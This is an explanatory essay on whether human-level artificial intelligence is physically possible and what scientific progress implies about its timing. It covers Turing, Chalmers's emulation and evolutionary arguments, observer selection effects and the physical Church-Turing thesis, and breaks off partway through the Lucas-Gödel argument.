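# Whether human-level artificial intelligence is possible in principle, and what the pace of science says about when

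## Human-level intelligence, copying, and the kinds of possibility

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) means an artificial system at least as capable as an average person across the range of intellectual tasks. Since the first electronic computers, people have argued about whether such a system could exist. One common argument for it has two steps. The first is that the brain is a physical system and no known law of nature forbids copying what it does, so human-level AI is possible. The second is that science has advanced so fast in the last few centuries that a technology we know to be possible should come before long.

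Whether nature permits a machine as capable as a person is a question about physics and brains. When anyone will build one also depends on money, knowledge, effort and luck, so a person can accept the whole argument from the brain and still expect no such machine for five hundred years. Much of the dispute also arises because writers on both sides use a few ordinary words ("possible", "human-level", "artificial", "copy") in more than one sense.

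### Turing's versions of the argument

The British mathematician Alan Turing gave an early form of the copying argument in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. One of his main reasons for optimism about thinking machines was that engineers can make machinery to imitate any small part of a man, such as a microphone for the ear or a television camera for the eye. He thought that replacing every part of a man with machinery was probably the sure way to make a thinking machine, but that it was much too slow and impracticable. He preferred to start with a "brain" that had almost no body and to try it on chess, languages and cryptography.

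This reasoning has a gap. The brain is also a part of a man, but success in copying the ear and the eye does not show that the brain can be copied. Turing partly filled the gap in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a radio talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, according to the Turing Digital Archive. He explained that a digital computer is universal, meaning that with the right program it can do the work of any other calculating machine. If brains are machines of that sort, a suitably programmed computer will behave like a brain.

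Turing then listed what a critic could reasonably challenge. The brain's behaviour must be predictable by calculation, at least in principle, which the physicist Arthur Eddington had denied because of quantum indeterminacy. The computer must also have enough speed and storage, and Turing guessed that it would need to be at least a hundred times as large as the one then running in Manchester. Finally, somebody has to write the program, which he compared to writing a treatise on family life on Mars while stranded on a desert island, short of paper and with no idea what to put on it.

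Turing thought that by the end of the twentieth century a machine would probably answer typed questions so well that people would have great difficulty telling it from a man. He gave this as his own opinion, with "plenty of room for others", and did not derive it from universality.

### Four claims about possibility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with a list of claims about what cannot be so or cannot be done, which seem to be true for quite different reasons. No one can be both a bachelor and married, because of what "bachelor" means. Nothing can travel faster than light, because of the laws of nature. Nobody can get from London to New York in less than an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. A person who says that human-level AI is possible could likewise be making any of these claims:

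1. **No contradiction.** The idea of a machine as capable as a person makes sense, unlike the idea of a married bachelor.
2. **Possible in principle.** The laws of nature permit it, with limits of time, money, energy and present knowledge set aside. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemology of Modality* gives the strict version: something is physically possible when it is logically consistent with the physical laws.
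3. **Technically feasible.** People can achieve it with resources and knowledge that they have or can expect to get.
4. **Likely by a given date.** The claim attaches a probability to a year. "Before long" is too loose for this purpose. The philosopher David Chalmers once stipulated that it meant "within centuries", where many enthusiasts had decades in mind.

Anything people can build obeys the laws of nature, and anything that obeys the laws of nature is free of contradiction. The reverse doesn't follow, because something free of contradiction may still break a law of nature, and something that obeys those laws may still be beyond what people can build.

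The laws of physics can allow something that is still far beyond what people can do, and making a gram of antimatter is an example. Antimatter particles match those of ordinary matter but carry the opposite charge. According to *Antimatter*, by the European particle physics laboratory CERN, the laboratory's Antimatter Factory delivers about 400 million antiprotons an hour when it is running, and its ALPHA experiment can turn them into as many as 3,000 atoms of antihydrogen an hour. Yet all the antiprotons from a year of non-stop running would hold about 500 joules, enough to light a 100-watt bulb for five seconds. In a separate explainer, CERN estimates that all its accelerators together, doing nothing else, could make at most about a billionth of a gram a year. At that rate, a gram would take about a billion years and some 25 million billion kilowatt-hours. Los Alamos National Laboratory's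 *Multiplying production of the world's most expensive material* (2025) likewise gives electric power as the reason that only tiny runs are feasible at present.

Unlike natural law, feasibility changes as knowledge grows. ALPHA can now make 15,000 antihydrogen atoms in a night, eight times faster than before, according to heise online's *10 Years Ago Still Science Fiction*. A gram of antihydrogen contains about 6 × 10²³ atoms, so making one would still take about 4 × 10¹⁹ nights at the new rate.

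It is also easy to confuse not knowing of a natural law against something with there being no such law. The first is only weak evidence for the second. We have stronger evidence that the laws of nature allow antimatter, because physicists have made some, and that they allow human-level intelligence, because several billion brains already have it. Whether they also allow human-level intelligence in things that people make is still an open question.

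These distinctions also help to classify objections. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) restates the physicalist argument in order to reject it. According to that argument, the brain is a finite physical system that changes according to physical laws, so a universal quantum computer could simulate it. The paper replies that this holds only for someone who can specify the system's Hamiltonian (the quantity that fixes how a quantum system evolves), the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, and the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. This may be an overwhelming practical objection, but it doesn't identify a law that the simulation would break, so on its own it bears on feasibility rather than physical possibility.

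*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) makes a similar distinction within computing, between dynamics that are computable in principle and a simulation that real hardware could run. It adds the condition that the simulation preserve whatever functional organisation mental states depend on. The paper treats it as an open question whether the brain's dynamics are computable even in principle.

### Whose level, and at what

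"Human-level" is usually defined by performance. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with an imitation game, in which an interrogator tries to tell a person from a machine by exchanging typed messages with both, so that looks and voice play no part. Turing conceded that the game might be unfair to a machine that thinks very differently from a person, but he argued that this objection wouldn't matter if a machine could play the game well. In *The Singularity* (2010), Chalmers similarly stipulated that intelligence be measured wholly by behaviour and dispositions to behave, which leaves consciousness and understanding as separate matters.

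We must still choose which humans to compare AI with. Chalmers set the bar for AI at an average human, and used "AI+" for anything more intelligent than the most intelligent human. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires artificial general intelligence (AGI) to have the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the score, using a model of human abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the AI systems in the 2025 study did not pass, because the definition requires parity across all ten abilities and the systems combined high scores in knowledge-heavy areas with serious deficits elsewhere, including long-term memory storage.

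Other definitions are more demanding. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni polled specialists about an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", as quoted in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017). Surveys of machine-learning researchers have tended to use definitions based on tasks or jobs. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), the definition for most respondents was that machines collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) defined the threshold both as machines that accomplish every task "better and more cheaply than human workers" and as machines that could do so for every occupation. Respondents gave much later dates for the occupations, which seems odd because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. *Thousands of AI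 Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) kept the occupation version.

The choice of definition affects the answer to "whether" as well as "when". An average person is an existing physical system, so that level of ability is plainly physically possible in some form. The best experts exist too, but no single brain has all their skills, so the claim that one system could combine them needs a separate argument. (A definition that lets machines qualify collectively avoids this problem.) The standard of "every task, better and more cheaply" has no natural example. It also includes price, so a machine that matched every worker alive would still fail it if it cost too much to run. The argument from the brain therefore most directly supports the modest standard, an average person's range of abilities, since a perfect copy of an average person would meet it.

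### Simulation and emulation

A "copy" of a system can be a simulation or an emulation, a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008 and that Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) use in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. Given the same inputs and starting conditions, a simulation matches the system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the inner processes that cause them. An emulation also reproduces those causal processes, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. A whole brain emulation does this for an entire brain, using measurements of its structure and activity. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the neurons.

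Their example is a large language model (a program that learns the statistical patterns of text) trained on one person's diary. It could convincingly reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, and it would count as a simulation. But a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it. If someone asked the model about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent a plausible one. A true emulation would retrieve the memory, or report that it had none.

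The diary model fails to copy one particular person, which is harder than reaching human-level intelligence. A language model that could do everything an average person can do would be human-level AI even if it got the diarist's life badly wrong. But the weakness behind the false memory also matters for performance, because a system that has learned only the patterns in its data is likely to make mistakes in situations unlike that data.

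Whether a program counts as an emulation also depends on the level its builders choose. A program that reproduces how neurons excite and inhibit one another, but treats each neuron as a simple switch, emulates the network and only simulates the cell. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on seven scales, including the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and the speed of the processes the model captures. They also set a minimum standard, which they call a "minimal brain emulation". A model that meets it counts as an emulation, but only measurement can show how faithfully it predicts what the real brain does.

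### Hard cases for "artificial" and "copy"

Suppose that each of the following performed as well as an average person on intellectual tasks. They would not all count as human-level AI.

In 1950, Turing wanted to let engineers use any technique to build a thinking machine, while excluding "men born in the usual manner". He considered requiring that the engineers all be of one sex, but rejected this because he thought it was probably possible to rear a complete person, in effect a clone, from a single skin cell. That would deserve the highest praise, but nobody would call it constructing a thinking machine. He therefore admitted only digital computers. Cloning copies a genome and leaves the rest to biological growth, so a human clone would only show that living human tissue can be intelligent, which we already know.

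Brain tissue grown in a dish is harder to classify. Turing's rule excludes it, but Chalmers allows that an AI need not be a computational system. If the tissue organised itself as it would in an embryo, it would resemble the clone without a body. The more its makers had to design its layout and training, the stronger the claim that they had built something. Even then, success would settle the question only for machines made of living neurons.

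An atom-by-atom duplicate of a brain would be artificial in the sense that people assembled it, though its design would come entirely from nature. The no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics forbids perfect copying of an unknown quantum state, but it does not rule out a duplicate with the same atoms in the same places and the same chemical bonds. Nobody knows how to make one, but anyone who holds that a brain's abilities depend only on its physical make-up at that level has to agree that the duplicate would have the same abilities. On that view, human-level artificial intelligence is possible in principle, if "artificial" covers anything people assemble. This leaves open whether a digital computer could have those abilities.

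A neuron-level program is an emulation that copies the brain's causal organisation but not its material. It satisfies even Turing's narrow rule. If it performed at the human level, it would show that human-level artificial intelligence is possible, and that the details its builders left out were not needed for that performance. Failure would show much less, since the builders might have left out something that mattered or measured it badly.

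The remaining case is a machine that has a person's abilities but shares none of the brain's design. Brains are poor evidence that any particular design of this kind will work, because they show only that one quite different design does. But the definition of human-level AI does not mention brains, so if such a machine could do what an average person can do, it would prove that human-level AI is possible as conclusively as the neuron-level program would.

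## Two arguments that it is possible: copying the brain and repeating evolution

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers gave two arguments that human-level AI will exist. The emulation argument is that we can copy the brain. The evolutionary argument is that natural selection produced human intelligence without a plan, so people working with a plan can produce it too. Both arguments end in a prediction, so each combines a claim about what is possible with a claim about timing.

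### The emulation argument

In outline, the emulation argument runs:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will be able to emulate it.
3. An emulation of the brain would be AI.
4. So, unless something stops us from using that ability, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers used "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in law-governed ways. The heart and the kidneys are machines in this sense, and he saw no reason to make an exception for the brain. The premise doesn't imply that the brain resembles a digital computer. Anyone who denies it has to hold that something besides these law-governed parts affects what the brain does, such as a nonphysical mind that moves the brain's matter. Chalmers found little evidence for that but didn't consider the matter entirely settled.

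*Introduction* (Awret 2012), the opening essay of a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper, lists two contributors who seem to reject both this premise and the next. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield holds that the brain is non-computational, and the AI researcher Francis Heylighen holds that it is inseparable from its immediate environment. Neither view counts against the first premise as Chalmers words it, because a brain that doesn't compute can still obey laws, and so can a brain together with its surroundings. In his 2012 reply to the symposium, Chalmers added that an emulation could include a body and a physical and cultural environment, though this would take more resources.

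The third premise is true almost by definition, because an emulation of the brain would behave roughly as the brain does, and Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour. The philosophers John Searle and Ned Block have argued that such a system might still lack a mind, but that would not settle what it could do. Fabiano, in *Emulation Argument For Human-Level AI*, calls the assumption about consciousness perhaps the most debated part of the argument. But if human-level AI is defined by performance, the second premise is the one that needs defending.

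### What supports the second premise

Chalmers gave two reasons to think that we will be able to emulate the brain. The first is that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as we like, so it can emulate any machine. The second is that we keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, and he saw no sign of a limit.

The reason based on physics, if correct, shows that the known laws allow a brain to be emulated. It requires arguing that physicists already know the equations that govern atoms under the conditions inside a skull, and that a computer can approximate the solutions to any accuracy we choose. The reason based on the record is weaker, because it shows only that nobody has met a barrier. There could still be one, just as there was a barrier to travelling faster than light that nobody had met in 1850.

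Critics have disputed this reasoning too. According to Awret, the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky denies that anyone can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely. Others argue from Gödel's theorem or quantum mechanics that the brain does something no computer can do. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AI equal to human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons. Chalmers answered the quantum objection by pointing out that an AI need not be a computer. If the brain relies on some unusual physical process, engineers could build a device that uses it too. This reply keeps the conclusion that human-level AI is possible but drops the argument from physics, which was about what computers can simulate. It depends instead on the expectation that people will learn to build with whatever the brain uses.

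Only the record of scientific progress bears on "before long". What the laws of physics allow doesn't change over time, so it can't favour one century over another. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument at the City University of New York, objected that extrapolation is a poor way to predict unless we understand what drives the trend, and that nobody understands intelligence that well. He was objecting to extrapolation from the growth of computing power, and on that point the two men disagree less than Pigliucci's tone suggests, since Chalmers wrote in the paper that software was the main bottleneck and that hardware trends were a poor guide. But the objection also applies to the broader appeal to progress. Decades of improvement in simulating cells and organs are little evidence of how much harder the brain will be, or of whether the improvement will continue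 until we can simulate it.

Chalmers later offered a rough timetable when pressed on the brain's complexity. He thought it more than likely that by 2100 we would simulate very well individual cells, their connections and how those connections change with use (plasticity). He allowed another century for whatever else matters inside neurons and in the brain's overall architecture, and one more for the body and its environment. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and said they were not science.

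### Deutsch's principle

In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch argues more generally that any physical change we can describe is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable by people with the right knowledge. If there were a third kind of change, which no law forbids but which nobody could ever bring about, whatever they knew, that permanent failure would be a regularity in nature. Deutsch holds that regularities have explanations, and that the explanation of this one would be a law of nature or a consequence of one, so a law would forbid the change after all.

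If Deutsch is right, anyone who grants that the laws of physics allow a human-level machine must also grant that people could build one if they knew how. The step from a regularity to a law is open to doubt, because people might fail forever at some task only because they can't reach enough matter and energy, and how much they can reach is partly an accident of history. That worry seems more serious for rearranging galaxies than for building something that does the work of a 1.4-kilogram brain on about 20 watts.

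The larger problem for anyone who wants a date is that the principle applies only "given the right knowledge" and puts no limit on how long that knowledge will take to find. Isaac Newton's laws of 1687 allowed artificial satellites, and he described how a cannonball fired fast enough from a mountaintop would circle the Earth, but the first satellite was not launched until 1957. Deutsch himself argued in a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon* that the laws of physics imply that artificial general intelligence must be possible, but that the field had made no progress towards it in six decades.

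### How much detail a copy needs

Chalmers's reason from physics concerns simulation at the level of particles. A small calculation shows why nobody could use it as a building plan.

The simplest quantum particles have two states. An electron's spin, for example, is either up or down when measured. Quantum particles can be in a combination of all their joint arrangements at once, so an exact description needs a separate number for each arrangement. Two particles have four arrangements (up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down) and so take four numbers. Each extra particle doubles the list, so *n* particles take 2ⁿ numbers. Ten particles therefore take 1,024 numbers, while ten coins lying on a table can be described with ten entries, each heads or tails.

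A brain has far more than 300 particles, but even for 300 the list has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, so a computer that stored one entry on every atom would be too small by a factor of about 20 billion.

The calculation rules out writing down an arbitrary quantum state of a whole brain on any ordinary computer, so the practical case for emulation depends on a coarser level of detail being enough. It doesn't prove that a simulation is impossible in principle, because a shortage of memory is a limit on resources. It also covers only the worst case, since many quantum states have much shorter descriptions, and a quantum computer could hold the state of 300 such particles in 300 qubits.

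There are good reasons to think that some coarser level is enough. People can still reason with a slight fever or after a cup of coffee, both of which disturb an enormous number of molecules in the brain, so their abilities can't depend on the exact state of every particle. In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Hanson argues that to emulate a biological system that processes signals, we need only identify its key internal signals and how each part turns inputs into outputs. These are usually a tiny fraction of everything physically going on. His example is the artificial ear, which some 200,000 people were using when he wrote. Lee, in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, quotes him as adding that nobody had to model the ear the way forecasters model the weather.

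The artificial ear is a favourable case, however, because engineers knew what the ear was for, they could ask patients what they heard, and the patients' brains learned to make sense of a crude signal. Nobody has a comparable list of the brain's key signals. An essay in The New Atlantis says that whole brain emulation can't work until we know which of the brain's physical properties we can leave out.

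The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2025) has criticised Chalmers for asking readers to suppose that a computer perfectly simulates every neuron, the other cells in the brain and all their interactions. He quotes the answer that a simulation only has to be humanlike and need not match any existing person. Godfrey-Smith replies that he was objecting to Chalmers's use of perfect simulation as a premise in arguing that simulated beings could have experiences. The answer he quotes is good enough for human-level AI, because performing at the human level doesn't require matching any particular person.

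### What could stop it

The emulation argument's conclusion holds only "absent defeaters". Chalmers defined a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a decision to ban the research would be a defeater.

Pigliucci thought that this made the argument empty, since any claim is safe if it comes with the words "unless something prevents it". Chalmers had tried to avoid that in the paper by counting something as a defeater only if it stops people from using a capacity they have. But he conceded in a footnote that the line is blurry for limited resources. Suppose that an emulation needed more electricity than the world generates. We could say that people have the capacity but are in unfavourable circumstances, which leaves the argument intact but with very little content, or that they lack the capacity,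 which makes the second premise false. Pigliucci has a point here, but his other objections are weaker. He said that Chalmers left AI undefined and gave no reasons for his premises, but the published paper defines AI and gives reasons for the premises. He also suspected that human intelligence isn't algorithmic in the way that computer programs are, but Chalmers's argument allows for that.

In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, the philosopher Prinz objected that Chalmers's full argument, which goes on from human-level AI to machines far more intelligent than people, proves both too much and too little. If such machines are likely to arise, Prinz argued, they have probably arisen already and we are probably living in one of their simulations, because simulated beings would greatly outnumber all others. Our creators would then probably destroy us before we could threaten them. Prinz also suggested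 that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might end human life first.

Chalmers replied that most simulations would probably run unobserved, much as scientists leave programs running overnight, so their creators would have little to fear from what went on inside them. Ordinary disasters are defeaters, which his conclusion already allows for. This exchange is about whether humanity will last long enough to build such machines, and nothing in it suggests that the machines would break a law of nature. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) also does not address whether such machines are physically possible. It criticizes the assumed growth in ability once machines start to improve themselves.

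### The evolutionary argument

Chalmers's second argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, we can too, before long. Evolution has no foresight and needed no intelligence to start with, so people who can plan, measure and learn from failure should be able to do it much faster. To rule out divine help and the like, he added that evolution did this "mechanically and nonmiraculously".

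Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, distinguish two arguments from evolution. The first is that blind search produced human intelligence, so the problem can't be all that hard, and engineers will probably solve it by some method or other. The second is that running an artificial version of natural selection on fast enough computers will produce intelligence.

Repeating evolution would take more computation than we could reach even after another century of hardware growth at the historical rate, on Shulman and Bostrom's estimate, unless engineers searched far more efficiently than nature did. The argument from difficulty doesn't require that computation, but it assumes that what was fairly easy for evolution is not extremely hard for engineers. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, this optimism about engineers needs support from something other than evolution.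 And if we were optimistic enough about engineers, we wouldn't need the example of evolution.

Both versions also assume that human intelligence was not very hard for evolution to produce. That seems obvious at first, since evolution produced it on the one planet whose history we know in detail.

### Why success on Earth may tell us little

We were bound to find ourselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, because otherwise nobody would be here to look. This is an observer selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain places or histories contain observers.

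Suppose that a billion planets have life. If intelligence evolves easily, say on half of them, there are 500 million civilisations. If it is hard, say it evolves on only two. In both cases, every civilisation that looks into its own past finds that intelligence evolved there, so our finding that it evolved here doesn't help us decide between the two. If we had instead picked one of the billion planets at random and found intelligent life on it, that would be strong evidence that intelligence evolves easily, because the finding would be 250 million times more likely in that case.

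Shulman and Bostrom use a far more extreme figure for the hard case, in which intelligence evolves on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Even if the observable universe contained 10²⁴ planets with life, which is a generous guess, the chance that intelligence would arise on any of them would be about 1 in 10⁹⁷⁶. At those odds, the objection also requires a universe that extends vastly beyond what we can observe, which may be the case.

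How much the selection effect matters depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. According to the self-indication assumption, the fact that you exist is evidence for theories on which more observers exist. In the example above, the easy theory has 500 million civilisations and the hard theory has two. If the civilisations have equal populations, the assumption favours the easy theory by 250 million to one. This is the ratio we would have got from picking a planet at random, so the selection effect disappears.

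Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to this assumption. But as Shulman and Bostrom note, it supports easy evolution on almost *a priori* grounds, with little need for evidence such as fossils. Many people also find its consequences hard to accept. For example, it implies that if we give any chance to there being infinitely many observers like us, we should be certain that there are.

The main rival is the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were randomly chosen from the observers who actually exist. It does not treat a theory as more likely merely because the theory implies more observers, so the selection effect remains. Anyone who prefers this assumption has to look for evidence in features of the history of life that our existence did not guarantee.

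### Octopuses and the dates of the hard steps

The best evidence of this kind comes from animals that are not our ancestors. Every necessary step on our own line must have succeeded for us to exist, but we would still be here if octopuses had stayed as unintelligent as clams. In slides on the same subject, Shulman notes that octopuses, crows and elephants all evolved their intelligence from a common ancestor that resembled a flatworm. So getting from a flatworm's nervous system to an octopus's or a crow's can't have been very hard, because evolution did it more than once.

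Shulman acknowledges that human intelligence could still have been a fluke in two ways. The step from the intelligence of a chimpanzee or crow to that of a human might be the hard one. Or the common ancestor of humans, crows and octopuses may, by luck, have had a type of nervous system that was easy to extend. The intelligence of crows and octopuses wouldn't count against this second possibility, because they inherited that nervous system too.

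The other source of evidence is timing. In 1983, the physicist Brandon Carter asked how long intelligence typically takes to evolve if nothing cuts the process short. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) retrace his reasoning in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. The Sun's stable life is about 10 billion years, and humans appeared roughly halfway through it. If intelligence usually took much less than 10 billion years to evolve, we should expect to be living on a much younger Earth. If it took about the same time, the pace of evolution would match the lifetime of the Sun by coincidence. Carter preferred the remaining option, that it usually takes far longer than the Sun will last. Very few planets would then produce intelligence, and most of those would do so late in their stars' lives.

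Carter concluded that our ancestors had passed one or two "hard steps", each of which would typically take a large part of the Sun's life or longer. The chance of completing *n* such steps by time *t* grows in proportion to *t*ⁿ, so on the rare planets where all the steps happen in time, their dates are distributed like random draws from the whole period available. On average they are evenly spaced, with the last at *n*/(*n* + 1) of the period. One hard step should come halfway through, and three should finish about 75% of the way through. The spacing is the same whether each step had a chance of one in a thousand or one in 10¹⁰⁰, so we may be able to use the dates to estimate how many hard steps there were, but not how hard they were.

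This counts against some accounts of how intelligence evolved. If it took five hard steps, all of them after the first nervous systems appeared less than a billion years ago, we would necessarily live just after the last one. The other four could have happened at any point in the Earth's 4.5 billion years, and the chance that all four happened in the most recent billion is (1/4.5)⁴, or about 1 in 400. With ten hard steps, the chance would be less than 1 in 700,000. But the timing doesn't count against a single hard step from apes to humans, because we would live just after that step however unlikely it was.

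Shulman and Bostrom reached a similar conclusion by considering convergent evolution and timing together. They found that, under the alternatives to the self-indication assumption, the evidence remains consistent with intelligence being exceedingly hard to evolve. But it rules out many particular ways in which evolving intelligence could have been hard, so they thought the evolutionary argument should still raise our confidence that human-level AI is feasible.

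### Were there any hard steps?

Mills and colleagues question whether we need hard steps at all. They consider the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, cells with nuclei, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. At first sight these fit Carter's model well. Each seems to have happened only once, and the gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, with the longest only two or three times the shortest. Newer estimates also suggest the biosphere has only 1.0 to 1.9 billion years left. That would put our arrival 70% to 80% of the way through the habitable period, which fits a model with several hard steps better than Carter's one or two.

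They propose instead that the Earth's surface was not fit for some of these developments until late in its history. If animals and humans each had to wait for the right environment, then the delay was long because the planet changed slowly, not because the steps were unlikely. A trait that appears to have evolved only once is also weaker evidence than it looks, because several lineages may have evolved it and all but one may have died out. Earlier supporters of hard steps had already raised this possibility. Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter's model, but they say they have a testable alternative, on which something like humans was a more probable result than Carter thought.

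This mostly helps the evolutionary argument, because it removes one of the main reasons for thinking that we were extraordinarily lucky. But it also weakens timing arguments like Shulman and Bostrom's. If the environment prevented complex animals from appearing until fairly recently, it is no surprise that all the steps towards intelligence are recent, and it becomes easier to believe that several hard steps happened close together.

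Most of the five candidates have little to do with AI. As Shulman and Bostrom remark, engineers can run computers on electricity and don't have to reinvent the chemistry that powers a cell. If photosynthesis was a one-in-a-trillion accident, that matters for the search for life on other planets but hardly at all for computer science. A hard step in the evolution of nervous systems or human thought would matter for AI, and Carter's original short list included a final breakthrough in brain development.

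Human-level intelligence is still physically possible, because it exists even if it evolved by a fluke. But luck does affect whether engineers should expect to find it without a similar fluke. Chalmers saw a similar weakness in the evolutionary argument in his 2012 reply. He relied mainly on the emulation argument and gave the evolutionary one a secondary role because of doubts about observer effects and the complexity of evolution's long history.

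### The route that proves it and the route taken

Chalmers thought it more likely than not that human-level AI would exist by 2100, but he wrote that his arguments "do not tell us how AI will first be attained". Besides copying the brain and artificial evolution, he listed direct programming, which he thought unlikely to succeed, and machine learning, in which a system acquires its abilities by training. Shulman and Bostrom similarly argue that evolution's success shows it is one way to produce intelligence, and that it may be neither the only way nor the easiest.

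The usual comparison is with flight. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, pointed out that birds, bats and insects had shown heavier-than-air flight to be possible long before people managed it. But the aeroplanes people built had fixed wings and propellers, so someone in 1890 who tried to predict the date of the first one from progress in building feathers and flapping joints would have been tracking the wrong technology.

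Bray (2011), a biologist at Cambridge, distinguished between matching human performance and reproducing the human brain. He agreed that within a decade machines could at least match human performance in any specified intellectual task, with sentience as the outstanding exception. But he thought we were "still in the dark ages" on reproducing a working human brain, without suitable tools to replicate the biological hardware and with no idea how to connect it up. A decade turned out to be too short, but he was right to expect the two efforts to progress separately. The language models that now do so much intellectual work came out of machine learning, and building them did not require scanning a brain.

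This limits what we can learn about dates from either argument. A correct forecast of the first whole brain emulation would give only a latest date for human-level AI, since another method may get there sooner. Slow progress in mapping brains is therefore weak evidence that human-level AI is far away. Even if machine learning stalled, somebody might still reach human-level AI one day by copying the brain, since it is a physical system.

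## Whether the brain does something no computer can do

The argument from physics for brain emulation assumes that a computer can calculate whatever a brain does, at least closely enough. The Church-Turing thesis, which dates from 1936, is about what people can work out with pencil and paper, so this assumption doesn't follow from it, though some philosophers have thought it does.

### From clerks to physical systems

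In 1936 a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living. Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, working independently, asked which calculations such a person could do by rote. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a rote procedure has a finite number of exact instructions and gives its result in a finite number of steps. A person could in principle carry it out without insight, using only pencil and paper. Long division is an example.

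The Church-Turing thesis says that a Turing machine can carry out every such procedure. A Turing machine is an idealised device that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape, following a fixed table of rules. There is good evidence for the thesis. Church and Turing started from very different definitions, but both definitions cover exactly the same mathematical functions. Turing also analysed how a clerk calculates. He assumed that a clerk can take in only a limited number of symbols at once and has a finite number of relevant states of mind, and he showed that, under these assumptions, a machine could do the same work.

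But a neuron isn't necessarily limited to what a clerk could compute with a pencil. Imagine a machine that takes one second over its first step, half a second over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on. It would finish infinitely many steps within two seconds. We could run any program on it and see whether the program ever stops, which no Turing machine can determine for every program. Presumably nobody can build such a machine, but that would be because of physics, not anything Church or Turing showed.

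The emulation argument therefore needs a different claim, the physical Church-Turing thesis, which holds that a universal computer can compute whatever a physical system does. Deutsch and the physicist Stephen Wolfram each proposed a version in 1985. Deutsch noticed that a Turing machine can't perfectly simulate a system whose quantities vary continuously, so a later version requires only that a computer can simulate the system to any chosen degree of accuracy. Searle once wrote that it follows "trivially" from Church's thesis that a computer can simulate the brain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Church's and Turing's arguments don't support claims of this kind at all, and whether the physical thesis is true is an open question.

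The logician Robin Gandy gave the physical thesis some support in 1980 by arguing that a machine made of discrete parts can do nothing beyond a Turing machine if there is a limit to how small its parts are and how fast signals travel between them. His argument doesn't cover continuous systems, and in 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a wave can start in a computable state, obey the ordinary three-dimensional wave equation, and still develop in a way that no Turing machine can approximate. Nobody knows whether nature allows such a starting state. Toby Cubitt and his colleagues have since found models of quantum materials for which no general method can determine whether there is a gap between the lowest energy level and the next. Cubitt concedes that the models are somewhat artificial. A computer might also be able to simulate a system even if no method answers every question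 about it, just as it can run a program without being able to determine whether the program will ever stop.

Piccinini (2011), in *The Physical Church–Turing Thesis*, defends a modest version of the physical thesis, which covers only the functions that physical systems compute. The bold version covers every physical process. The emulation argument needs something like the bold version, but only for brains. It doesn't matter if no computer can simulate some exotic material, as long as the brain doesn't rely on anything similar. A critic therefore has to identify something brains do that computers can't. The best-known attempt comes from mathematical logic.

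### The Gödel argument

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms with rules for deriving theorems from them. It is consistent if it never yields both a statement and its denial. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed that for any consistent system S that can do a moderate amount of arithmetic, we can construct a sentence that means, in effect, "S cannot prove this sentence". If S proved it, the sentence would be false, and Gödel showed that S would then be inconsistent. So S can't prove the sentence, and since that is what the sentence states, it is true.

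The philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, used this result to argue that the mind is not a machine:

1. Any computer that produces truths of arithmetic corresponds to some formal system S, because we could write down its starting assumptions and operations as axioms and rules.
2. If S is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence, which is true but which the computer can never produce.
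3. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
4. So the person can do something that the computer can't, and the person's mind is not that computer.

A programmer could add the missing sentence as a new axiom. But the new system would have its own Gödel sentence, so Lucas could repeat the argument against any computer anyone proposed.

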